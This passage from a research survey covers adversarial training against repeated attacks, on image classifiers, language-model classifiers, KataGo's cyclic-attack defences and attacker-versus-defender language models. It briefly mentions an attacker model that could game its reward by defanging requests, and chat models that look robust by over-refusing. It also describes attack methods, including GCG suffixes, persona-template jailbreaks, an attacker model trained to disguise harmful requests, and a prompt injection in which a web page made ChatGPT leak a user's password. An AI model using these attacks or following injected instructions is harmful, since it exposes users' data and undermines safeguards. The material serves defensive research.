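The teacher stays fixed in all these experiments except the one with a moving average. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CIARD* that a fixed teacher becomes less reliable as the student improves, because attacks on the student fool the teacher more and more often. Their method, also named CIARD, uses two teachers, one trained on clean images and one robust. The student learns from the clean teacher on unaltered images and from the robust teacher on attacked ones. An extra term, the push loss, drives the student's output on attacked images away from the clean teacher's when the clean teacher is wrong.

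The robust teacher stays frozen for the first 50 of 300 epochs so that the student can learn the basics from it. After that, the teacher also trains on the adversarial examples generated during the student's training, using their true labels and a very low learning rate. This improves the teacher, whose soft labels then train the student.

The gains from updating the teacher were small. The table shows Lu and colleagues' results for an 18-layer student on CIFAR-10 as they added the parts of the method one at a time.

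| Version | Robust accuracy, PGD | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher, no push loss | 53.84% | 87.76% |
| Updated teacher, no push loss | 54.03% | 88.63% |
| Updated teacher and push loss | 54.54% | 88.86% |

Updating the teacher raised accuracy on unaltered images by 0.87 points and robust accuracy by 0.19 points, which could easily be noise. The full method ranks first mainly on a score that averages the two accuracies. Under another version of the PGD attack, its robust accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 53.9% for Zi and colleagues' older method, though the older method was almost 5 points less accurate on unaltered images. With MobileNet-V2 as the student, the gap in robust accuracy grew to 5.6 points.

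Lu and colleagues tested with single-step attacks, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and an attack that only queries the network, but not with AutoAttack, so their results are hard to compare with Lee and Chung's. Their comparison of versions also doesn't show whether attacks on the student are better for training the teacher than attacks on the teacher itself, or whether epoch 50 is a good time to unfreeze the teacher. They didn't measure the teacher's confidence either. Training the teacher on hard labels should make it more certain about the training images, including those the student cannot learn, and on Lee and Chung's account that would make it a worse teacher. The very low learning rate may keep this effect small, and measuring the teacher's entropy before and after the updates would show whether it does.

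## Language-model classifiers trained on a growing pool of attacks

Human writers are slow and expensive, so Wallace and colleagues could run 20 rounds only by limiting the text to ten paragraphs. A program that searches for attacks can run dozens of rounds on many models. Nikolaus Howe and colleagues did this in a study first posted in July 2024 and later revised. They wanted to know whether robustness gets easier or harder to achieve as language models get larger.

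They used two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion), and fine-tuned them as classifiers with two possible answers. There were six tasks:

- Spam: is an email spam?
- IMDB: is a film review positive or negative?
- Helpful and Harmless: in which of two conversations does an assistant behave better?
- PasswordMatch: do two passwords match?
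- WordLength: which of two words is longer?

In most of the experiments, the attacker could only add a few tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the input. One attack added nonsense beginning "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick" to an automatic message about a failed download. The message is still not spam, so copying the original label is safer with added tokens than with word swaps. Copying the label is less safe for Helpful and Harmless, where the added text follows the second conversation and can be read as part of it.

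The main attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), with ten added tokens. In each iteration, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist 256 replacements for each token, tries 128 single-token changes from that list, and keeps the best. RandomToken, a much simpler attack, replaces all ten tokens with random ones until the classifier makes a mistake or the attempts run out. BEAST builds its attack string one token at a time, keeping several candidates at each step.

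### What each round trains on

Each round has four steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples and add all 200 results to the pool, including attacks that failed.
2. Draw 1,000 examples, at most 800 of them from the pool and the rest from 20,000 clean ones.
3. Train the current model on these 1,000 examples.
4. Save a copy of the model, which the next round attacks.

In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on the project's early results, Gleave (2024) explained that the clean examples are included because a model trained only on attacks would forget its original task.

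| Round | Attacks in the pool | Attacks drawn | Clean examples drawn | Share of the pool drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 100% |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 | 100% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 800 | 200 | 40% |
| 60 | 12,000 | 800 | 200 | 7% |

From round 5 onwards the pool holds more attacks than a round can use. The first pool, which Szegedy and colleagues kept for digit images, made room by replacing a random part of its contents. Howe and colleagues keep everything and choose what to train on. They rank all stored attacks twice, by how recent they are and by how high the model's loss on them is, and average the two ranks. An attack with average rank $r_i$ gets the weight

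$$w_i=e^{0.005\,r_i}$$

where a higher rank means a newer or more successful attack. A rise of about 140 places doubles the weight.

In round 10, an attack from that round has about 90 times the weight of an equally successful one from round 1. But if the oldest attack in the pool has the highest loss and the newest has the lowest, the two have the same weight, so old attacks that remain effective stay in use.

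Howe and colleagues trained larger models for fewer rounds to keep computation similar across models. The smallest Pythia model got 60 rounds, a model with a billion parameters got 8, and the largest got 5. The largest model's pool never held more than 1,000 attacks, so the results provide little evidence about how to choose from a large pool when training a large model.

### Why the attacks get stronger

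If the attack stays the same, the model soon resists it so well that the search finds almost nothing, and the pool fills up with failures. Howe and colleagues therefore increased the number of GCG iterations from round to round. In round $r$ of $R$, the attack runs for

$$k=8+\frac{r}{R}\,(64-8)$$

iterations. With eight rounds, that gives 15, 22, 29, 36, 43, 50, 57 and 64. The attacker can still add only ten tokens, so the set of allowed changes stays the same and only the search within it becomes more thorough. Starting low also saves computation. These eight rounds use 316 iterations per attacked example, compared with 512 if every round used 64.

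The saving matters because searching for attacks takes far more compute than training. In the last round, GCG may have to test 200 × 64 × 128, or about 1.6 million, altered inputs. Training on 1,000 examples takes about as much compute as running the model on 3,000.

### More rounds and larger models

Before adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. According to Gleave, GCG's success rate on Spam fell from around 90% to 10% as Pythia grew about a thousandfold, but some other tasks showed little trend. Later tests of ready-made models also found that size was a poor guide to robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers that flag unsafe text and found that smaller versions did better within two families. LlamaGuard-3 scored 59.9% with one billion parameters and 48.4% with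 eight billion. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven chat models and found that larger ones tended to be more robust, but the trend was not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, twice the rate for a Llama model with 3 billion.

Adversarial training affected robustness much more than model size did. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Howe and colleagues measured the success rate by running new attacks on held-out examples against each saved model. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed level or rose.

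Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness. Those that started out more robust kept their lead but did not extend it. The attack schedule complicates the comparison of rounds, however, because by round 5 the largest model was training on 64-iteration attacks, while the smallest was still training on attacks of about 13 iterations.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the released Pythia data under a preregistered plan. He calculated the computation needed to reduce the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack to 10%, including the search for training attacks. On Spam, this computation grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much computation to become robust, but ten times as much for its original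 training. As a share of the original training computation, the amount needed for robustness fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for one with 2.6 billion parameters. The exponent was also below 1 on the three other tasks he analysed, though the interval for WordLength was too wide to support a conclusion.

This result is good news for developers of large models, but Canale warns that the training schedule may explain part of it. Small models trained for more rounds on attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably increased the compute they used and made compute seem to grow more slowly with model size than it does. The four smallest models shared a schedule, but the exponent estimated from them alone could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87.

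Additional rounds may also stop helping when the attacker learns too. *FORK* (2026) describes updating an attacker and a guardrail (a safeguard placed around a language model) four times each. Most of the guardrail's gains came early. After that, the average attack success rate stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%, and each later update to the attacker made it more successful against the current guardrail. These figures come from the training examples, so they show how the attacker and guardrail progressed during training but don't measure how well the guardrail would work elsewhere.

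*RvB* (2026) reports a test of whether a guardrail hardened over four rounds forgets old attacks, which Howe and colleagues' tests with new attacks don't show. Later versions resisted the first round's attacks better than earlier versions did, so there was no sign of forgetting. The guardrail also blocked 45% of new attacks by the last round, up from none at the start.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

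Howe and colleagues also tested models trained on GCG suffixes against attacks that differed from the training attacks in strength, method or position.

| Attack in the test | Result after training on GCG suffixes |
|---|---|
| GCG with 128 iterations, where training stopped at 64 | More robust at every size |
| BEAST, a weaker attack | Much more robust at every size |
| GCG string inserted 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones often improved slowly or levelled off |
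| GCG string at the start of the text | No size was reliably robust |

On Spam, large Pythia models passed the test with the string moved a short distance from the end, but small ones failed. All the Qwen2.5 models passed, but the smallest has 0.5 billion parameters, and Pythia models of that size passed too. On Harmless, a much harder task, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed. Models of all sizes failed the test with the string at the start, though it used only one training run per model because it took a lot of compute. The models had evidently learned something about where attacks appear, as well as how to ignore irrelevant text.

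Training on a weak attack gave much less protection against a strong one. Training on RandomToken cut GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and large models benefited even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models can improve just by learning to treat strange suffixes as suspicious, whereas large models already do this and need harder examples. In Canale's reanalysis, no model trained on RandomToken reached the 10% target against GCG, whatever its size or training compute.

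Later work on chat models found that the length of the training attacks also matters. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) trained Mistral-7B on GCG suffixes of either 5 or 20 tokens and tested it on suffixes of increasing length. Against the original model, at least 92% of attacks succeeded at every length. With 5-token training, the success rate rose from 11% on the shortest suffixes to 70% on longer ones. With 20-token training, it never exceeded 12%. Robustness can therefore carry over to much longer suffixes, provided the training suffixes are not too short.

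A change in the kind of attack is harder to defend against. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained models that score texts, including rerankers, which order search results by relevance. They compared two attacks. HotFlip, like GCG, uses gradients to swap tokens. The other attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the score rises.

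| Training of the reranker | HotFlip success (average number of steps) | Success of inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97.9% (62) | 21.1% |
| HotFlip swaps | 88.3% (178) | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 100% (52) | 0.2% |
| Several methods combined | 94.5% (151) | 0.3% |

Each kind of training helped only against its own attack, and combining them gave most of both benefits. HotFlip still succeeded most of the time after the model was trained on swaps, because Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps. But it needed almost three times as many steps as before that training, so a test with a small step limit would have made the model look nearly safe.

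### The cost of attack and the cost of defence

An attacker who spends more computation succeeds more often, and Howe and colleagues found that the relationship is smooth enough to fit with a simple formula. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is the computation spent, then roughly

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=c\,\kappa^{a}$$

where $c$ and $a$ depend on the model, task and attack. When success is rare, doubling the computation multiplies the success rate by about $2^a$. With $a=0.5$, for example, a rate of 1% would rise to about 1.4%. Adversarial training made attacks less effective at the same cost. On Spam, an attacker who spent a millionth of a Pythia model's original training computation succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After the developer had spent a hundred-thousandth of that computation on adversarial training, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of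 the time.

Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs per input for a 2% chance of success, and how this amount grows with the compute used for adversarial training. For a model of fixed size, doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If, for example, the attacker's compute grew as the square root of the developer's, the developer would need four times as much compute to double the attacker's. The attacker's compute grew even more slowly when the attack in the test differed from the one in training.

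Adversarial training protected larger models more than smaller ones. Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage at any given size, but that defenders could eventually gain it if this trend continues. Gleave was less hopeful in his talk on the earlier results. He said that the balance heavily favoured the attacker and that scale did not change it much, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets.

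The revised conclusion depends on the trends continuing beyond the models tested and on attackers continuing to use the same methods. The comparison is also stricter on the defender than it first appears, because it sets adversarial training, which a developer does once, against an attack on a single input, which an attacker would have to repeat for each new input. However, an attacker who found one string that works on many inputs could spread the effort across them.

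Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation it takes to break Qwen2.5 chat models. With GCG, breaking the model on half of a set of harmful requests took about 20 trillion arithmetic operations for the smallest model and 400 trillion for one with 14 times as many parameters. Most of this twentyfold increase arose because the computation for each GCG step grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. Howe and colleagues had likewise found that GCG needed similar numbers of iterations to break Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. With ready-made templates, such as instructions to play a character who never refuses, the larger model took only 2.8 times as much computation to break. An attacker can choose the method that needs less computation, so a defence that only makes GCG slower may hardly increase the computation an attack requires.

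### Where chat models and agents differ

A spam filter's mistakes are easy to count because each message has one correct label. A chat model can give a harmful answer in many ways, and a person or another model has to judge whether it did. It can also seem robust because it refuses too much, and a test made up only of attacks would not reveal that it refuses harmless requests too. Howe and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests and saw trends like those for classifiers, but they adversarially trained only the classifiers.

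Chat models also go through several stages of training, and a later stage can undo protection from an earlier one. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Template-based attacks succeeded on 50% of requests after the model trained on example answers, 67% after it also trained on people's preferences between answers, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The experiment suggests that developers should run new attacks after every later stage, but it doesn't measure how long the effect of adversarial training lasts, because none of these stages was adversarial training.

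Agents can be attacked in more ways because they take actions as well as write text. Gleave described an attack on ChatGPT that began when a user pasted in a web address. Hidden instructions on the page made ChatGPT open a second address that included a password from the user's earlier chats. The attacker didn't need to add anything to the user's message, and the harm came from a sequence of actions that no single label covers. Gleave expects that enough adversarial training will remove attacks that rely on nonsense suffixes. But he thinks some social manipulation attacks, such as giving the model a persona, could get worse as models become more capable, because they pick up more misleading patterns from their data.

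## Nine rounds of attack and defence in the game of Go

Like an agent, a Go program takes a long series of actions, but the rules of the game determine whether it succeeded. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures an opponent's group by occupying every empty point next to it, and then removes its stones.

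David Wu created KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far above human level. He explained how it works in a 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and outputs the most plausible next moves and each player's chance of winning. A search then tries those moves and the likely replies, and uses the network again to rate the resulting positions. The search makes the program stronger than the network alone. KataGo plays against itself in this way, and the network trains to predict the moves the search preferred and the winner of each game. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of moves the search evaluates before KataGo plays one.

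### The cyclic attack

Tony Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights or gradients. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits, and 72% when KataGo used ten million, although amateur players can beat the attacker.

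The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attack. The attacker first forms a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones, which by now form a closed ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, most simply by capturing the small group inside it. But it keeps rating the ring as safe until the attacker captures all of it and wins the game. An amateur can learn to carry out the attack without a computer.

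In Go, the adversarial example is a board position that the attacker has steered the game into. Any competent player can see that the ring is in danger. The attack success rate is the attacker's win rate.

### Why Go looked favourable

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of defending KataGo. They expected Go to be one of the easier domains to make robust. KataGo plays much better than people do, and the researchers estimate that a version from late 2023 needs only 64 visits to exceed the highest human rating on record. An attacker can do little on each turn except place one stone on a legal point, whereas someone attacking a chat model can write anything. Go is also a contest, so a player who never falls for an attack is a better player. It does not force the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness that Balcan and colleagues'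 linear classifier faced.

The defenders also had a well-defined target, since people understand the cyclic attack well enough to teach a novice how to avoid it.

Tseng and colleagues report the computation used for each attack as a share of the computation used to train the defender. They measure both in GPU-days, each equal to one day of computation on a V100 graphics processor. A share of 100% would not be impressive, because repeating the defender's entire training would produce an equal opponent that won half its games.

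### Training on hand-made positions

Wu had already begun the first defence. Since December 2022, KataGo has started some of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack is under way. These made up 0.08% of games at first, and later a few tenths of a percent as players online found other kinds of ring. Nobody has to label the positions, because the network learns from how the games end. But if neither copy of KataGo detects that the ring is in danger, the wrong side may win, and the network then learns from a misleading result.

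The original attacker stopped winning against the defended versions. When researchers fine-tuned it against them, however, it found new ways to win.

| KataGo version | Attacker | Attacker's compute, as a share of KataGo's | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original, fine-tuned | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
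| December 2023 | The same, fine-tuned further | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | "Big ring" attacker | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | "Big ring" attacker | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the attacker's win rate against this defence from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. They don't give the number of visits for the 92% figure, but it was presumably small, since the big-ring attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

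The 8% can mislead in both directions. Almost all of KataGo's total went into learning to play Go rather than resisting attacks, while the attacker's total includes the training it inherited from earlier attackers. The fine-tuning that produced the big-ring attacker took only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the 41,511 that had gone into the May 2024 version of KataGo.

That last attack came after a second round of defence. In February 2024, Wu added training positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December version. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker lost all of about 200 games at 512 visits. But the new attacker won with a larger, oblong ring. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then used the same idea to beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt, without computer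 help.

Unlike the others, the gift attack doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a shape where it would normally take one stone back. The attacker has arranged the board so that taking it back would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. One of the attacker's groups that had seemed lost then survives. The attack depends on KataGo searching very little, and the attack's win rate drops sharply when KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits.

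### Nine rounds of the loop

Wu's defence responded to attacks as people found them, with months between updates. Tseng and colleagues next ran the loop systematically, starting from the undefended 2022 KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. Each round went as follows:

1. Fine-tune the defender, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
2. Stop when the defender's win rate against that attacker levels off.
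3. Freeze the new defender and fine-tune the attacker against it, giving the defender few visits at first and more as the attacker improves.

They chose the 18% after preliminary trials. The defender learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves in games against the attacker, so those games supply about 10% of its data. When they supplied 20% or more, the defender often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and when they supplied 5% or less, it was slower to learn to beat the attacker.

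KataGo trains on samples from a window of its most recent data, so older games normally drop out. Here the window started at 68 million rows, enough to keep the games from every previous round. It therefore worked as a pool of past attacks, although Tseng and colleagues say they had not planned this.

Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In round 4, the defender learned to beat an attacker in 8 GPU-days, while finding the next attack took 1,195. Defending against a known attack takes little compute in Go, and the compute needed to find new attacks limited how many rounds the project could run.

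The final defender was still superhuman, but its training had traded a little strength in ordinary play for robustness. With 4,096 visits each, the 2022 version it had started from won 66% of their games. Go may not require this trade-off in principle.

### What the win-rate grid shows

Tseng and colleagues played every attacker against every defender to see whether the defenders had forgotten earlier attacks. They arranged the attackers' win rates in a grid with a row for each defender and a column for each attacker, both in the order they were trained.

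| Part of the grid | Who plays whom | Usual winner |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Each defender against the attacker trained to beat it | Attacker, especially when the defender has 16 visits or fewer |
| Below the diagonal | Later defenders against earlier attackers | Defender, given at least 16 visits |
| Above the diagonal | Earlier defenders against later attackers | Attacker |

The defenders did not forget old attacks. Each one beat the attacker it had trained on and all the ones before it, so the attackers' win rates were low below the diagonal, where a late defender meets an early attacker. At 256 visits, every defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker from the previous round. The large data window probably explains much of this.

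Each new attacker generally still beat the older defenders, even though the attackers' windows were too small to keep games from earlier rounds. Both sides kept what they had gained, whereas the linear classifier's weights flipped back and forth.

However, the defenders rarely reached a 100% win rate against attackers that play Go badly. In the first round, progress levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and another 47 GPU-days of training did not bring the win rate to 100%. All the defenders remained easy to beat when they used only a handful of visits.

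The ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including what it inherited from the original attacker and the previous eight rounds, used 26% as much compute as the defender's.

Tseng and colleagues also tested the defenders against an attacker from outside the loop, the cyclic attacker that had beaten the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits. The defenders resisted it increasingly well up to round 4, then stopped improving. By the final round it won only 5% of games. The loop's ninth attacker, by contrast, won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never trained against. The loop therefore seems to have covered more kinds of cyclic attack than the hand-made positions had up to that date.

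### A fresh attacker

The ninth attacker had an advantage over an outsider because its predecessors had trained against every earlier defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new attacker against only the final defender. They started from an early copy of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack and could beat the undefended KataGo only at a single visit.

This fresh attacker found its own cyclic attack. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, it leads the defender to build a large ring that includes several bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones facing each other across a gap. These joints are normally strong, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the defender can connect at the other. The attacker surrounds the ring and threatens to split one of the joints. The defender connects as usual and so fills the last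 empty point next to its own ring. It could have saved the ring by capturing any of several stones that the attacker had left exposed.

The new attacker won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the defender's compute. It did not win by searching more than the defender, and it still won 13% of games with its search switched off.

The fresh attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are about 5% of the defender's total of 28,296, but that total includes 21,681 for the original KataGo and 2,223 for the original attacker. The nine defences and the eight attacks they had to counter before the final test took about 4,390 GPU-days. The fresh attacker used roughly a third of that, so the attack still took less compute than the extra work of making KataGo robust, but the difference is much smaller than the 5% suggests.

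### What more search can repair

The defender did far better against new attackers when it searched more. This was also true against a second new attacker, which started from the fully trained original and tends to pass on its first few moves.

| Attacker against the final defender | Share of defender's compute | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, from an early copy | 5% | 512 | 81% |
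| Fresh, from an early copy | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| New, from the original attacker | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| New, from the original attacker | 9% | 4,096 | 5% |
| Ninth attacker of the loop | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth attacker of the loop | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |

The undefended KataGo had lost 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, so the loop made high-search play considerably harder to attack. Users who can run thousands of visits per move are therefore protected against attackers with limited resources. But the ninth attacker can still win at 65,536 visits, even though it trained only against defenders with up to 512.

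It is also hard to tell how close the two new attackers were to succeeding at high search. Both had stopped improving by the end of training, but the original attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found the strategy that beat KataGo at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues therefore decline to predict what a longer run would have achieved. The starting point and the order of training opponents may matter as much as the amount of compute.

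### Replacing the network's architecture

Another possible cause of the weakness was KataGo's use of a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network combines information only from small neighbourhoods, so it takes many layers for information to cross the board. Wu had suggested that these networks learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

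Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer from scratch by self-play. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimated that it matched the best human players at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic attacker, without further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The attack took 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, which is a lot compared with the 563 GPU-days spent training the transformer. The result is still strong evidence about the cause, because a small convolutional network trained in the same way was also highly vulnerable to this attacker, so the attack did not depend on anything peculiar to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they became better at ordinary Go.

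A single position on an 11 by 11 board isolates the mistake. Black is winning, but with 512 search visits the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone so that the ring was no longer closed, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly.

Architecture may still make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer blocks defended better against the cyclic attacker than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues note that this hybrid network was still vulnerable, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

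### Why each defence failed on the next variant

Tseng and colleagues attribute these failures to poor generalisation and too little diversity in training. All nine attackers in the loop used a ring but built it differently. The second put a very large group inside it. The fourth to sixth marked out territory of their own and let the defender come in and close the ring there. The ninth settled on a tiny diamond of stones. A person would see these as the same attack, with the same answer, but, like the cautious threshold learner, a defender that had learned to beat one version still lost to the next.

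In a reply to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of the work, Wu explained why there are so many versions. Rings differ in size, the safety of the group inside, the number of empty points around each group, and many other features, which combine in an enormous number of ways. Ordinary fights between large groups vary just as much, but they come up often enough in self-play for the network to learn them fairly well, whereas rings are rare. An attacker finds one or two of the resulting flaws more or less by chance, and once it wins, nothing pushes it to find others.

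In the Go Magic interview, he also gave an example of a rule that can fail. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent cannot fill. Players usually judge whether an eye is real from the four points diagonal to it, and if the opponent holds two of them, the eye is probably false. But a ring can live with two eyes that both look false by this rule. People find this confusing at first too, but usually understand it once someone explains it.

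The gift attack doesn't fit this account so easily. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule against repeating a position changes. The shape is common in normal games, where that rule hardly ever matters, so he suspects that the network has learned to ignore the rule. It would then be generalising too much, rather than too little. The blind spot is also only two or three moves deep, so a little more search repairs it.

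Another possible explanation for the loop's failure is that later defenders stopped improving because the attackers they trained against were too weak. In training, the attackers in rounds 5 to 8 never got beyond defenders with 64 visits, and three of them did poorly against the defenders they were meant to beat. If weak attackers were the cause, nine rounds with stronger ones could have produced a much more robust program without any change in how well it generalises.

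A larger experiment could separate these explanations. If a program trained against many strong and varied attackers still lost to a new one as easily as before, lack of diversity would not be the main problem. If training against strong attackers that all used the same kind of ring were enough to stop new attackers that used other kinds, the claim about poor generalisation would be wrong. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they call for ways to find varied attacks with less computation. They also suggest training with populations of opponents, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

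A commenter in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the original attack, had suggested that KataGo might have one or two bugs that some adversarial training would remove, or that there might be a new exploit however many problems its developers fixed. The results so far look more like the second possibility. If attacks were running out, each new attacker should take more compute to find than the last. It's unclear from these rounds whether this happened, because the compute used to find attackers rose and fell between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days per round, and the team stopped the runs for different reasons, including high compute use and slow progress.

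### KataGo since the experiments

Wu has continued to add cyclic positions to KataGo's training data. He told Go Magic in March 2026 that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are so many possible combinations that the network will always get some large ring wrong. The progress he reports is on known kinds of position, where training on stored attacks had worked before.

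KataGo's networks have also changed since Tseng and colleagues attacked the May 2024 version, which belonged to an older series. They left the larger networks that KataGo began to release that month for others to test. According to KataGo's training site, KataGo began using an even larger network for self-play in April 2026. Later that year it released networks built on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

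None of this shows how the new networks would do against a newly trained attacker. KataGo's ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, which don't try to build rings, and the undefended 2022 version was also superhuman by that kind of measure. No one appears to have published an attempt to train an attacker against the larger networks or the new transformers. The closest evidence comes from the 2024 transformer, which was a much weaker player and had no cyclic positions in its training data. An attack on the 2026 networks would therefore be the first test of a stronger transformer combined with several more years of hand-made positions.

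## Language models trained against attacking language models

Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender by having them play Go against each other. Developers now train language models in much the same way. One model writes attacks, another responds to them, and developers update both with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The attacker scores when the defender fails, while the defender scores by resisting the attack and, in some versions, by still completing its task.

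Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak rewords a harmful request so that a chat model answers it instead of refusing. A prompt injection puts instructions into material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. Gleave's example of the leaked password was a prompt injection.

A third language model usually judges whether each attack worked. It takes the place of the oracle teacher, but it makes mistakes, and both the attacker and the defender train on its judgments.

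### Why an attack has to work some of the time

Two of the systems below, CHASE and DACE, use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model produces a group of responses to the same prompt, and training compares each response with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

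Suppose the defender gives four responses to an attack. Three are safe and score 1, and one is harmful and scores 0. Subtracting the mean, 0.75, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives each safe response +0.58 and the harmful one −1.73. If all four responses are safe or all four are harmful, every score equals the mean and the defender learns nothing from the attack. The attacker has the same problem when the defender never fails. The loop therefore works only while the two models stay fairly close in strength.

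### Three cycles of CHASE

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used an attacker with 14 billion parameters and, as the defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. They gave the attacker no examples of jailbreaks, only instructions to rewrite a harmful request while keeping the intent, so it had to discover by trial and error which disguises worked.

An attacker that scores points just for avoiding a refusal can cheat by turning the request into a harmless one. The defender is then right to answer, much as the correct label changed when a word swap turned "kid" into "girl". To prevent this, Markasserithodi and colleagues multiply two scores, each between 0 and 1:

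$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}}$$

The first score is 0 if the defender refuses and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing its answer is. The second is a judge's rating of how fully the answer serves the original request. Multiplying illustrative scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the attacker 0.09, whereas averaging them would give 0.5. On 100 examples, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of three of the paper's authors.

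The defender's training ran into the limitation of GRPO described above. The original Llama refused none of the successful rewrites in its training set, so nearly all its responses to them scored 0 and gave almost no signal. Reinforcement learning still raised its refusal rate on these rewrites to 48%. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many responses to each rewrite, kept the best refusals, and had another model write refusals for the rewrites that had none. They fine-tuned the defender on all these refusals, along with refusals of plainly harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones.

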